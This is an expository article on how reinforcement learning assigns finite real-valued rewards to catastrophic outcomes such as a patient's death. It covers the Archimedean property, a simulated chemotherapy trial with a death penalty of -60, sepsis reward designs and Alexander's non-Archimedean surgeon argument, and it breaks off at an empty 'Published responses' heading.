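# Real-valued rewards and infinitely bad outcomes in reinforcement learning

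## Rewards, returns and the Archimedean property

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions, without being shown the right answers in advance. After acting, it receives a number that scores what happened, and over many trials it shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon, control robots and plan medical treatment. The scores are real numbers, so whoever sets up a task has to give a finite score to everything that can happen in it, including the patient's death in a medical task.

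### How an agent learns from rewards

The program that learns is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. On a surgical ward, the state might be a patient's age, diagnosis and test results, the action the choice of operation, and the reward a score for the outcome. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes clinical trials similarly, with the current patient's features as the state and the treatment as the action.

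The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare two policies the agent needs a score for a whole course of events, since an action that pays well today may do harm next week. That score is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

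G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy explains that discounting has two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite, even for a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed bounds. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts towards the sum.

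The same action in the same state can turn out well or badly, so a policy has many possible returns, each with its own probability. The agent ranks policies by expected return, which is the sum of each possible return multiplied by its probability. This is an instance of the maximum expected utility principle in decision theory, under which the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand therefore contributes a thousandth of its penalty to the expected return.

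An agent seldom knows the probabilities and has to estimate expected returns from experience. Many methods do this by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action a in a state s, or Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking a in s and then choosing the best available action at every later step. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a simple procedure for estimating these values converges. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects a single entry:

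new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′. The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of the return, which combines the reward received with the table's estimate for everything after it. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

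Suppose the old entry is 10, α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, the reward is 2 and the best estimate in the new state is 20. The bracketed term is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so the new entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the entries converge to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest entry in each state.

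### The rate of exchange

Rewards are real numbers by a very stable convention. *Neural and Tensor Networks in the Study of Quantum Annealing Processors* (2026), a dissertation from a neighbouring field, gives the usual definition of the reward as a function that assigns a real number to each combination of state, action and next state.

The convention rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, put forward. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can express a goal only if the goal involves no incomparability (where neither of two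 outcomes is better, but they are not equally good) and no incommensurability (where values have no common measure).

Rewards need a common measure because returns are sums of rewards and expected returns are weighted averages. Any two rewards therefore set a trade-off between the outcomes they score. If a surgical complication has a reward of −1 and a death has a reward of −1,000, then a thousand complications count exactly as much as one death, and one certain complication counts as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The agent acts on both comparisons even if the person who chose the rewards had neither in mind.

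Choosing smaller numbers does not help, because only their ratio matters. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a task with death at 1 and a complication at 0.001 is the same task as before.

Defenders of single-number rewards see the rate of exchange between objectives as a strength. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hold that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, in a passage that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes to dispute. Their view is convincing enough for most pairs of objectives. A delivery robot, for example, should trade some speed for some battery life, and a weight sets how much. The view runs into trouble when a goal is not supposed to be traded against others at any rate.

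In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) list infinite rewards among four main difficulties in designing rewards. They write that some events, such as a patient's death, should be avoided no matter what, but that an infinitely negative reward breaks the classic algorithms, so designers end up picking arbitrary finite values.

If the update rule above receives r = −∞ even once, the entry becomes −∞, whatever it was before. It stays −∞ because every later update mixes finite experience with the old entry. Any positive probability times −∞ is also −∞, so if death has reward −∞, an operation that kills one patient in a million has the same expected return as one that kills half of its patients. If every available action carries some risk of death, the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

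### The Archimedean property

With infinity excluded, the penalty for death is some finite number. Call its size M, so that the reward when the patient dies is −M. A basic fact about the real numbers then limits what M can do:

For every real number r > 0 and every real number y, there is a whole number n such that nr > y.

The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number r, however small, add up to more than any given number y. Any whole number of copies n greater than y/r is enough, so for r = 0.5 and y = 1,000, n = 2,001 works. The nineteenth-century mathematician Otto Stolz named the property after Archimedes, who stated it as an axiom in *On the Sphere and Cylinder*. The rational numbers have it too, so it still holds when a computer stores rewards as fractions of limited precision.

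Now let r be the penalty for a complication and y the penalty for a death. If r = 1 and y = M, more than M complications count as worse than one death. When M = 100, 101 complications are enough. A designer who finds this unacceptable can raise M to 1,000,000, but then 1,000,001 complications are enough, and some number will be enough for any finite M.

The count assumes that the penalties add up without discounting, or that the complications all fall in the same step, perhaps across many patients. At γ = 0.99, a series of complications at one per step has a total penalty of at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, even if it never ends, so an immediate death at M = 1,000 outweighs it. But discounting also shrinks the penalty for a later death, so it doesn't ensure that a death always outweighs a series of complications. A death 230 steps from now has a discounted penalty of only about 99, slightly less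 than that of an endless series of complications starting today. Within any single step, M complications still equal one death.

An order or number system is non-Archimedean if it contains an amount that some smaller positive amount can never reach, however many times it is added to itself. For example, suppose we describe each outcome by a pair (deaths, complications) and compare outcomes by deaths first, using complications only to break ties. No number of complications can then outweigh one additional death. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter, then by the second, and so on.

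Under this rule, (0, 5) is better than (0, 7), and (0, 1,000,000) is better than (1, 0). Adding together n copies of one complication, (0, 1), gives (0, n). This is better than (1, 0) for every n, so no number of complications is as bad as one death.

The rule ranks any two different pairs, so no outcomes are incomparable, but the order has no common measure for deaths and complications. Suppose we give each outcome the single cost M × deaths + complications. These costs rank outcomes correctly when there are few complications. But once n exceeds M, the outcome (0, n) costs more than (1, 0), which contradicts the rule that deaths come first. Increasing M only raises the n at which this happens.

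### Two operations

A finite penalty can be outweighed when complications accumulate. It can also be outweighed when the bad outcome is uncertain, as in a choice between two imaginary operations. Operation A carries a 1% risk of death and brings a benefit of 10 if the patient lives, while operation B carries a 2% risk and brings a benefit of 50. The benefits might represent pain relief or recovered movement.

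| | Chance of survival | Reward if the patient lives | Chance of death | Reward if the patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 99% | 10 | 1% | −M |
| Operation B | 98% | 50 | 2% | −M |

As an MDP this is about as small as a task can be. There is one starting state, the patient before surgery, with two actions, and each action leads either to survival or to death, where the task ends. Only one reward ever arrives, so discounting plays no part and the return is simply that reward. The expected returns are:

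A: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−M) = 9.9 − 0.01M

B: 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × (−M) = 49 − 0.02M

In each formula, the first term is the benefit weighted by the chance of living to enjoy it, and the second is the penalty for the risk. Raising M by one point lowers A by 0.01 points and B by 0.02. Surgical records can supply the 1% and the 2%, but somebody has to choose M.

The two formulas are also the true Q-values of the two actions, but a learning agent has to find these values by trial. In a hundred trials of operation A, there is a 37% chance that no patient dies. The agent's estimate then climbs towards 10 whatever the size of M, because the agent has never received the penalty. When a death occurs, the estimate can fall far below the true value. With M = 1,000 and a step size of 0.1, a single death takes the estimate from 10 to −91, while the true value is −0.1. So even when everyone agrees on M,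 a large penalty for a rare event is hard to learn from.

Researchers disagree about whether any finite M can state such tasks correctly. Alexander (2020) argued in *The Archimedean trap* that real-valued rewards must mislead the agent in some tasks, because the outcomes form a non-Archimedean order. Alexander concluded that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, which should at least be able to attempt such tasks. Some researchers propose replacing the single real-valued reward with comparisons, ranked criteria or larger number systems, while others keep it and try to calculate how large M has to be or how much risk to allow.

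## The simulated cancer trial in which death cost 60 points

Later critics singled out one value of M from a simulated chemotherapy trial. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) wanted trials to discover new treatment plans, whereas standard trials only evaluate plans already proposed. Their agent chose a dose every month and received a reward of −60 if the patient died. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) credits them with the first use of Q-learning for chemotherapy dosing.

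### The simulated patients

Two numbers describe each simulated patient: tumour size T and toxicity W, which stands for the loss of general health. Both start at a random value between 0 and 2. At the start of each of six months the patient receives a dose D between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest acceptable dose. The two numbers then change by these amounts, with T₀ and W₀ for the starting values:

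Change in T = 0.15 × max(W, W₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

Change in W = 0.1 × max(T, T₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

A dose above 0.5 tends to shrink the tumour and raise toxicity, and a dose below 0.5 does the reverse. Poor health also makes the tumour grow faster, and a large tumour harms health. If the tumour size T reaches 0, the patient is cured and the tumour never returns. Zhao and colleagues meant the model to represent a plausible generic cancer.

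Patients die at random, at a rate that grows exponentially with W + T. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), which later reused the model, gives the monthly rate as exp(W + T − 4). If the rate is constant through the month, a patient with W + T = 2 has a 13% chance of dying that month. At 3 the chance is 31%, and at 4 it is 63%.

In these equations, the drug adds as much to toxicity as it takes off the tumour. W + T at the end of the month is therefore the same for every dose that leaves some tumour behind, and so is the risk of death in that month. While the tumour remains, W + T rises every month whatever the dose. The risk falls over time only for a cured patient, who can do without the drug.

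### Learning the doses

Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients on random doses as training data. The first dose was always at least 0.5, so that every patient started with some treatment. Tumour size, toxicity and dose are continuous, so a table with one entry per state and action cannot hold the Q-values. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated them by regression, working backwards through the six months without discounting.

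In the sixth month, the Q-value of a dose is that month's expected reward, and the regression estimates how it depends on T, W and D. For the fifth month, the regression predicts that month's reward plus the highest Q-value available in the sixth. The procedure repeats back to the first month. The learned regimen gives each patient, each month, the dose with the highest estimated Q-value.

The study used two kinds of regression. Support vector regression fits a smooth surface to the data and ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. The extremely randomised trees method builds 50 decision trees, each of which splits the patients into groups at randomly drawn cut points, and averages their estimates.

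To test the results, Zhao and colleagues simulated a second trial with 200 new patients on each of 11 treatments: the learned regimen and ten constant doses from 0.1 to 1.0. The averages after six months, for both versions of the learned regimen and four of the constant doses, were:

| Regimen | Toxicity | Tumour size | Sum | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, support vector regression | 1.276 | 1.993 | 3.269 | 44.2% |
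| Learned, randomised trees | 1.328 | 1.866 | 3.194 | 44.1% |
| Constant dose 0.1 | −0.411 | 4.737 | 4.326 | 24.0% |
| Constant dose 0.4 | 1.217 | 2.654 | 3.870 | 37.7% |
| Constant dose 0.7 | 3.016 | 1.203 | 4.219 | 27.5% |
| Constant dose 1.0 | 5.141 | 0.257 | 5.397 | 0.3% |

The best constant dose for survival was 0.4, and the learned regimens improved on it by more than six percentage points. They were not the best on toxicity or tumour size alone, but after lagging for the first three months they had the lowest sum of the two. Constant doses are a weak baseline, though, because they continue after the tumour has gone. The comparison did not include a simple rule of giving high doses until cure and none afterwards.

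### The reward function

The reward for each month has three parts, for survival, toxicity and tumour size. If the patient dies, the reward is −60 and the other two parts do not apply. Otherwise the agent receives the sum of the toxicity reward and the tumour reward:

| What happens during the month | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60 |
| Toxicity falls by 0.5 or more | 5 |
| Toxicity rises by 0.5 or more | −5 |
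| The tumour is at 0 at the end of the month | 15 |
| The tumour shrinks by 0.5 or more but remains | 5 |
| The tumour grows by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Any smaller change in toxicity or tumour size | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues justify the −60 by noting that most phase III trials, the large trials that compare a treatment with existing care, use overall survival as their main measure of success. This supports a high penalty, but not 60 in particular. They describe the 15 only as a relatively high bonus for a cure. In their discussion they write that it is unclear how other numbers would change the regimen, and they call for more work on the question and close collaboration with clinicians on the reward.

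One simulated patient starts with a tumour of 1.05 and toxicity of 0.30, and receives monthly doses of 1.00, 0.74, 1.00, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 under the learned regimen. With these doses, the equations give a reward of 0 in each of the first two months. In the third month he gains 15 points because the tumour disappears and loses 5 for toxicity from the high dose. The tumour is still at 0 at the end of months four, five and six, so the formula, taken literally, adds another 15 each month. His return is 55 if he survives.

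### What 60 points commit the agent to

One death costs as much as twelve months of sharply rising toxicity, or as much as four bonuses of 15 are worth. Suppose a treatment either cures the patient, for 15 points, or kills, for −60, and the alternative is worth 0. With a risk of death p, the treatment has the higher expected return if

(1 − p) × 15 − p × 60 > 0

which holds for any p below 15/75, or 20%. The agent will therefore accept a 19% risk of killing the patient for the sake of a cure. With a penalty of 600 the limit is 15/615, about 2.4%.

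The limit is higher still if the bonus recurs every month. A cure in month three then earns 15 points four times, for a total of 60, which is the same size as the penalty for a death. Toxicity aside, the agent would accept any risk of death below 50% in that month. Zhao and colleagues state none of these limits, and a clinician who looked only at the table of rewards could easily miss them.

If the penalty for death is M = 60, operation A from the previous section has an expected return of 9.9 − 0.6 = 9.3, and operation B has an expected return of 49 − 1.2 = 47.8. The agent therefore chooses B, even though B carries twice the risk of death. A large enough finite penalty would reverse the choice.

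### From an example to an argument

Fürnkranz and colleagues used the trial to argue that agents should learn from comparisons, and they repeated the trial using that method. They cited the −60 as a striking example of a largely arbitrary reward. They counted four thresholds and eight scores that the reward function needs, and argued that in medicine such a function "will always be subject to debate".

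The patient whose tumour started at 1.05 supports their point about the thresholds. After his cure, his toxicity falls by between 0.44 and 0.49 a month, just short of the 0.5 that would earn 5 points. Even with no drug, it would fall by only 0.495. For a patient whose tumour started at 1.00, stopping the drug would lower toxicity by exactly 0.5 and earn 5 points in each of the last three months. The two patients' health would hardly differ, but their returns could differ by 15 points, as much as the bonus for a cure.

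They also go beyond their source when they write that Zhao and colleagues noticed a strong influence of these numbers on the results. Zhao and colleagues called the effect unclear and reported no tests of other values. The equations give some reason to expect that the size of the death penalty matters less here than elsewhere. In months that leave some tumour behind, the dose has no effect on that month's risk of death. A cure earns the bonus and also lets the risk fall afterwards, so the bonus and the penalty often favour the same doses. Finding out how much the 60-point penalty mattered would require rerunning the simulation with other penalties.

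Wirth and colleagues drew a different objection from the same trial. They cite it as a task that calls for infinite rewards, because death "should be avoided at any cost". The 2012 objection was that nobody could justify 60 over 50 or 100, and better evidence about what patients and doctors want might at least narrow the range. If Wirth and colleagues are right, every finite number is wrong and more evidence won't help. Alexander's argument from the Archimedean property belongs with their objection.

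Zhao and colleagues presented their reward as an attractive way to trade off efficacy against toxicity and death. They did not claim that death should be avoided at any cost. In their model every dose, including zero, carries some risk of death, so "at any cost" can only mean something like making that risk as low as possible before considering anything else.

### Why minus infinity fails

The most direct way to put "at any cost" into a reward is to set it at minus infinity. As explained earlier, any risk of death then makes an action's expected return −∞, so operations A and B tie:

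A: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

B: 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × (−∞) = −∞

The designer chose an infinite penalty to make the risk of death decisive, but the size of the risk now has no effect on the choice.

A reward of minus infinity for death works when some action carries no risk of death. That action has a finite value, so the agent prefers it to every risky one. The simulated cancer trial offers no such action, because an exponential death rate is never zero. In the sixth month every dose has a value of −∞, so the highest Q-value is also −∞. The fifth month's values are calculated from that maximum, and so on back to the first month, so all doses tie in every month.

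An agent that learns by trial may not rank the operations equally at first, because its estimate for each stays finite until the first death. Until then, its ranking depends on luck. The chance of a hundred trials without a death is 37% for A, as before, and 13% for B. If A has caused a death and B has not, the agent prefers B. It also tends to favour whichever operation it has tried least, since that one has had fewer chances to cause a death.

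The arithmetic then breaks down. Programmers often write the Q-learning update in an equivalent form:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [new estimate − old Q(s, a)]

If the old entry and the new estimate are both −∞, the bracket contains −∞ − (−∞), which has no defined value. Standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number", and every later calculation that uses the entry gives the same result.

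The regression methods of Zhao and colleagues would run into problems even sooner. Support vector regression fits a surface close to the data, but any finite surface is infinitely far from a patient whose return is −∞. A regression tree predicts the average return of the patients in each group, and a single death makes that group's average −∞.

### How researchers price death now

Much of the recent clinical work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and uses hospital records instead of simulated patients. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, describe a widely used reward that is 0 at every step until the last, when it is +R if the patient survives and −R if the patient dies. R can be any positive constant. The choice doesn't matter as long as there are no other rewards, because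 it then changes only the scale. This reward ranks death above every other harm only because it doesn't penalize any other harm.

Rewards given only at the end make learning slow. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that such rewards are simpler and harder to misspecify, but make poorer use of the data and give noisier estimates. Many researchers therefore add small rewards along the way, and the size of R then matters.

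In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), survival earns 25 points, death loses 25, and each one-point rise in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, loses 1 point. Survival and death are 50 points apart, so a one-point rise in SOFA counts as much as an extra 2 percentage points of risk of death. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) uses ±15 for survival and death and apparently 0.125 for each point of SOFA, though its printed formula repeats one coefficient where another seems intended. If 0.125 is right, a one-point rise counts as much as an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk, about a fifth of the 2022 rate, and neither rate is obviously the correct one. The 2022 study chose its weights after trying several, while the 2024 study took its weights from earlier work.

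Cancer researchers also still set reward values by hand. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) adds up separate rewards for tumour size, weight, side effects, response to the drug and death. A complete response adds 120 points, and progression of the cancer subtracts 60, the same penalty that Zhao and colleagues gave for a death.

*Enhancing Personalized Bladder Cancer Treatment Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward at −100 for a death from bladder cancer, −10 for a recurrence of the tumour and −5 for a death from other causes. The last penalty may be small because treatment has little influence on other causes of death. But if a treatment did affect them, for instance by damaging the heart, the agent would accept one additional death from other causes to prevent one recurrence.

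In lecture slides on a lung-cancer trial, Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) take the patient's survival time as the total reward. Death then needs no separate penalty, because the reward stops accumulating when the patient dies. This reward still implies a trade-off, since a 10% chance of ten more years is worth the same as one more year for certain.

*medR* (2026) removes death from the reward and uses it only afterwards, to judge whether a reward function leads to good treatment. It argues that death is a noisy signal in intensive care because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best treatment. In its experiments, a reward based on the outcome alone produced a policy that agreed less with the treatment survivors had received. This is evidence against learning from deaths alone, but it doesn't show how much a death should count alongside other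 rewards.

Nobody seems to have directly answered Zhao and colleagues' question about the effect of the reward numbers. *Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (2023) reused their simulation and its three-part reward to test a new algorithm. Nobody in clinical reinforcement learning appears to have run the same trial with penalties for death of 60, 600 and 6,000 and compared the resulting doses.

In the closest experiment, Tan and colleagues used 25,370 intensive-care stays to train policies with the same algorithm on four different rewards. One reward counted only survival, two added measures of the patient's condition, and the fourth came from discharge summaries that a language model graded from 1 to 5. They then checked whether patients did worse when their doctors departed further from each policy. For deaths in hospital, the summary-based and survival-only policies gave nearly the same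 result. The larger differences were in recovery and the amount of treatment, and the survival-only reward was associated with more aggressive care. These are associations in past records, so they do not show what would happen if doctors followed the policies.

This experiment varied the kind of reward, not the penalty for death, but its grading scale sets a penalty of its own. Grades 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and grades 3 to 5 are for survivors. In training, a comparison counts for more when the two grades are further apart. Death after a long decline (2) and survival in very poor condition (3) are one grade apart, as are a partial recovery (4) and a good one (5).

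## The robotic surgeon with an endless list of bad procedures

Alexander formalizes the objection that every finite penalty for death is wrong, using a robotic surgeon as one of his examples. The surgeon could perform an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. He concludes that no real-valued rewards can make each procedure's punishment significantly harsher than the last while keeping all of them significantly milder than the punishment for death.

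He does not say how many procedures there are, but the argument works only if the list is endless. The argument uses a more general version of the Archimedean property.

### The generalised Archimedean property

The ordinary Archimedean property is about adding copies of a number, and nobody can add surgical procedures together in that way. Alexander therefore restates it using only the relation "significantly less than". For real numbers, he fixes a gap r > 0 and calls x significantly less than y if x ≤ y − r. His Lemma 2 then reads:

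If x₀, x₁, x₂, … is an infinite sequence of real numbers, each significantly less than the next, then every real number y is significantly less than some xᵢ.

Suppose instead that some y is not significantly less than any xᵢ. Then every xᵢ is below y + r, so the sequence has an upper bound. Because its terms are real numbers, it also has a least upper bound z. Since z − r is smaller than z, it is not an upper bound, so some xᵢ is greater than z − r. The next number in the sequence is at least r larger than that xᵢ, so it is greater than z. This contradicts z being an upper bound, so the supposition is false.

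The ordinary property also gives a shorter proof. Every step adds at least r, so xᵢ is at least x₀ + ir, which eventually exceeds any given number. For example, if r = 10 and x₀ = 0, then x₇ is at least 70, so 60 is significantly less than x₇.

The lemma makes sense for anything people can rank, even if they cannot multiply it. Alexander defines a significantly-ordered structure as a collection X with an ordering ≪, where a ≪ b means that a is significantly less than b. The structure is Archimedean if every endless sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … eventually rises significantly above any given y in X, meaning that y ≪ xᵢ for some i.

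One of his examples of a non-Archimedean structure comes from computer science. For an input of size n, one algorithm might take about n steps, another n², another n³, and so on without end. Each is significantly slower than the one before on large inputs. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is significantly slower than all of them.

### Accurate measurement and Proposition 5

To measure such a structure is to give each thing in it a real number. Alexander calls a function f from X to the real numbers accurate if there is some r > 0 such that, for all a and b in X:

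a ≪ b if and only if f(a) ≤ f(b) − r

The gap r can be any positive number, but it must be the same for every pair. Significant differences have to come out as r or more, and all other differences as less than r. Proposition 5 states that no function accurately measures a non-Archimedean structure. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose that f accurately measures a non-Archimedean structure, with gap r.
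2. Because the structure is non-Archimedean, it contains an endless sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and some y such that y ≪ xᵢ is false for every i.
3. Because f is accurate, each f(xᵢ₊₁) is at least r more than f(xᵢ).
4. By Lemma 2, f(y) ≤ f(xᵢ) − r for some i.
5. Because f is accurate, this means that y ≪ xᵢ, which contradicts step 2.

The proof is sound, and the result is close to one that measurement theorists already had. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced the semiorder, a kind of ranking in which small differences do not count. Theorists have since asked when real numbers can represent a semiorder with a fixed threshold. According to *Partial representations of orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024), it is well known that they can do so only if no endless rising chain stays below some item and no endless falling chain stays above one. *A Debreu's Open Gap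 Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) states that a second, technical condition called s-separability is also needed.

### The surgeon's list

Rewards rank outcomes by how good they are, but the surgeon example ranks them by how bad they are, so the reward for each outcome is minus its badness. If we number the procedures 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write a ≪ b when a is significantly less bad than b, then the procedures form an endless rising sequence with death above all of them, and Proposition 5 applies.

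The definition depends on the direction of the ranking. If we rank the same outcomes by goodness, the list runs downwards and contains no endless rising sequence, so it counts as Archimedean. Real numbers still cannot measure goodness accurately here, because if they could, reversing every sign would give an accurate measure of badness, which is impossible. Bosi and colleagues avoid this problem by ruling out endless chains in both directions.

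Real-valued rewards work for a finite list of procedures. For n procedures, the rewards −r, −2r, …, −nr, with −(n + 1)r for death, keep a gap of r between consecutive outcomes. With five procedures and r = 10, the rewards run from −10 to −50 and death gets −60. This is an instance of a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes. *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* (Pouzet and Zaguia, 2017) explains that real numbers with a fixed gap can represent any semiorder on finitely many items.

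The designer needs to know the length of the list before choosing the penalty for death. If death is already fixed at −60 and the gap at 10, the designer cannot fit a sixth bad procedure above death. The designer must either lower the reward for death or narrow the gaps.

With an endless list, the only option is to narrow the gaps between rewards. For example, procedure i could have a reward of −(1 − 2⁻ⁱ), and death a reward of −2. The procedures' rewards are −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 and so on, which approach −1 without reaching it. This ranks every procedure correctly and puts death more than one point below all of them. But procedures 1 and 2 are 0.25 apart, procedures 2 and 3 are 0.125 apart, and the gap keeps halving.

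Real-valued rewards can preserve the order of the surgeon's list and even keep death well apart from everything else, but no formula can keep a fixed minimum gap r > 0 between each procedure and the next. The list is endless, and if every reward lies between 0 and −M, at most M/r of the gaps can be as large as r.

Alexander acknowledges this in a remark after the proposition. He notes that if a real-valued measure preserves the order of such a sequence, its values must converge, so tiny measurement errors will eventually exceed the differences between them. He suggests that something similar might explain why scores on different ability tests are less closely correlated among highly intelligent people.

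### Whether a learner needs the gap

The shrinking gaps matter most to an agent that learns from noisy rewards, because it has to average over many trials. According to *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025), the number of trials needed to tell apart two averages that differ by Δ is proportional to σ²/Δ², where σ measures the spread of the noise. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials, so the number needed to tell procedure i from procedure i + 1 grows as 4ⁱ.

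How fast it grows depends on the formula for the rewards. Suppose procedure i has a reward of −(1 − 1/i) instead, so the rewards are 0, −1/2, −2/3, −3/4 and so on. The gap after procedure i is then 1/(i(i + 1)), which shrinks much more slowly. The table gives the number of trials of each procedure that an agent needs to rank the pair correctly with 95% probability, if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

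| Procedures to tell apart | Trials of each, halving gaps | Trials of each, slower formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 222 | 49 |
| 10 and 11 | about 227,000 | 655 |
| 20 and 21 | about 238 billion | about 9,500 |

The slower formula makes the task far easier, but the number of trials still grows under any formula. If the gaps never widen and add up to at most M, the i-th gap is at most M/i, so the number of trials grows at least as fast as i².

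An agent usually has no reason to rank procedures 20 and 21, because it only needs to find the best one available. *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture* (2026) gives a baseline for the number of trials needed to find the best of several options. The baseline is the sum of 1/Δ² over the other options, where Δ is an option's distance from the best. With procedures 1 to 10 and halving gaps, the sum is only about 53, because procedure 1 is well separated from the rest. If a patient's condition rules out everything except procedures 10 and 11, the sum is about 4.2 million.

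In that second case, the rewards also misrepresent what is at stake. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* considers a learner that is penalized for each trial, and finds that if the learner knows the gap is tiny, it does better to guess than to keep testing. This is sensible for most tasks, but procedure 11 is by assumption significantly worse than procedure 10, and an agent that follows the rewards would in effect choose between them at random. I think this is the strongest case for calling such rewards misleading.

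An agent that knows the exact values has no such difficulty, because it can pick the larger of two numbers however close they are. So can a learner in a task without noise, where one trial of each procedure reveals its reward. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can distinguish only the first 53 rewards in the halving scheme and rounds all later ones to −1, but a program that stores exact fractions can go further.

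Much therefore depends on what "significantly worse" means. It might mean worse by at least some fixed amount, such as an extra day in intensive care. Procedure 1,000 would then be at least 999 days worse than procedure 1, and anyone who ranks every procedure on the endless list above death must believe that no number of days in intensive care is as bad as dying. Some people do believe this, but it is a value judgement and can't be derived mathematically.

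Alternatively, each procedure might take the patient half of the remaining way towards some limit short of death. The differences in harm then shrink, and the halving rewards describe them correctly. On this reading, Proposition 5 still holds, but its definition of accuracy is wrong to require a uniform gap.

### Whether medicine contains such a list

An operation is a sequence of small movements, and in principle there is no longest sequence, so a surgeon's limited set of instruments and movements doesn't necessarily rule out an endless list of procedures. Alexander partly addresses this in a footnote to a neighbouring example, in which an agent composes songs one piano key at a time. He quotes Wang and Hammer's observation that decisions are often about "composed actions", which usually offer infinitely many possibilities.

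Having infinitely many possible operations does not guarantee an endless list of the right kind. Suppose each procedure adds one more unnecessary incision. Each addition makes things worse, but after enough incisions the patient dies, and the list ends. Prolonged suffering has a similar limit. If each step adds a day of severe pain and nobody lives with it for more than 100 years, there are at most about 36,500 steps. A gap of 1 per day then works if death has a reward of about −36,501.

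Counting patients gives a more plausible endless list. Under the deaths-first rule described earlier, any number of complications is better than a single death. Each complication harms a different person, so there is no obvious reason for the hundredth to matter less than the first.

A single number can represent even this order. Suppose the total penalty for an outcome is d + c/(c + 1), where d is the number of deaths and c the number of complications. The total is 5/6 for five complications, just under 1 for a million, and 1 for one death. But an agent adds up rewards as they arrive, so the penalty for each new complication has to be the increase in this total. That penalty is 1/2 for the first complication, 1/6 for the second, and 1/10,100 for the hundredth. The hundredth patient's complication counts about 5,000 times less than the first patient's, only because it came later.

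This version shows better than the surgeon example why someone might want a uniform gap. In practice the list is still finite, because any real hospital treats a finite number of patients, so a large enough M keeps both the order and the gap.

Alexander expects readers to doubt his claims about music and surgery, and says he uses them only to make the argument intuitive. He relies instead on mathematical theories, whose ranking by strength does contain endless lists of this kind. He also lists ethical value among structures that might be non-Archimedean, citing John Stuart Mill's view that people would not give up some pleasures for any quantity of a lesser one, but he calls such examples speculative.

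### Certain harms and risks of death

In the surgeon example, each procedure leads to a known harm, with no probabilities involved. The question is whether real-valued rewards can represent how these harms compare with each other and with death. This question is easy to confuse with the claim that no benefit justifies any risk of death, partly because Alexander introduces the problem with Wirth and colleagues' remark that death should be avoided at any cost.

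An agent can rank death below every procedure on the surgeon's endless list and still accept a small risk of death to avoid the mildest one. With the halving rewards, the mildest bad procedure has a reward of −0.5 and death has a reward of −2. A 1% risk of death, with no harm otherwise, has an expected reward of 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, so the agent prefers the risk.

Finite rewards may also fail without an endless list of outcomes. A patient might refuse any risk of death for the sake of a benefit. This preference involves only three outcomes: the benefit, no change, and death. Real numbers can rank these three with any gaps we like. If finite rewards can't represent the preference, it is because of how expected returns weight small probabilities.

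### Published responses

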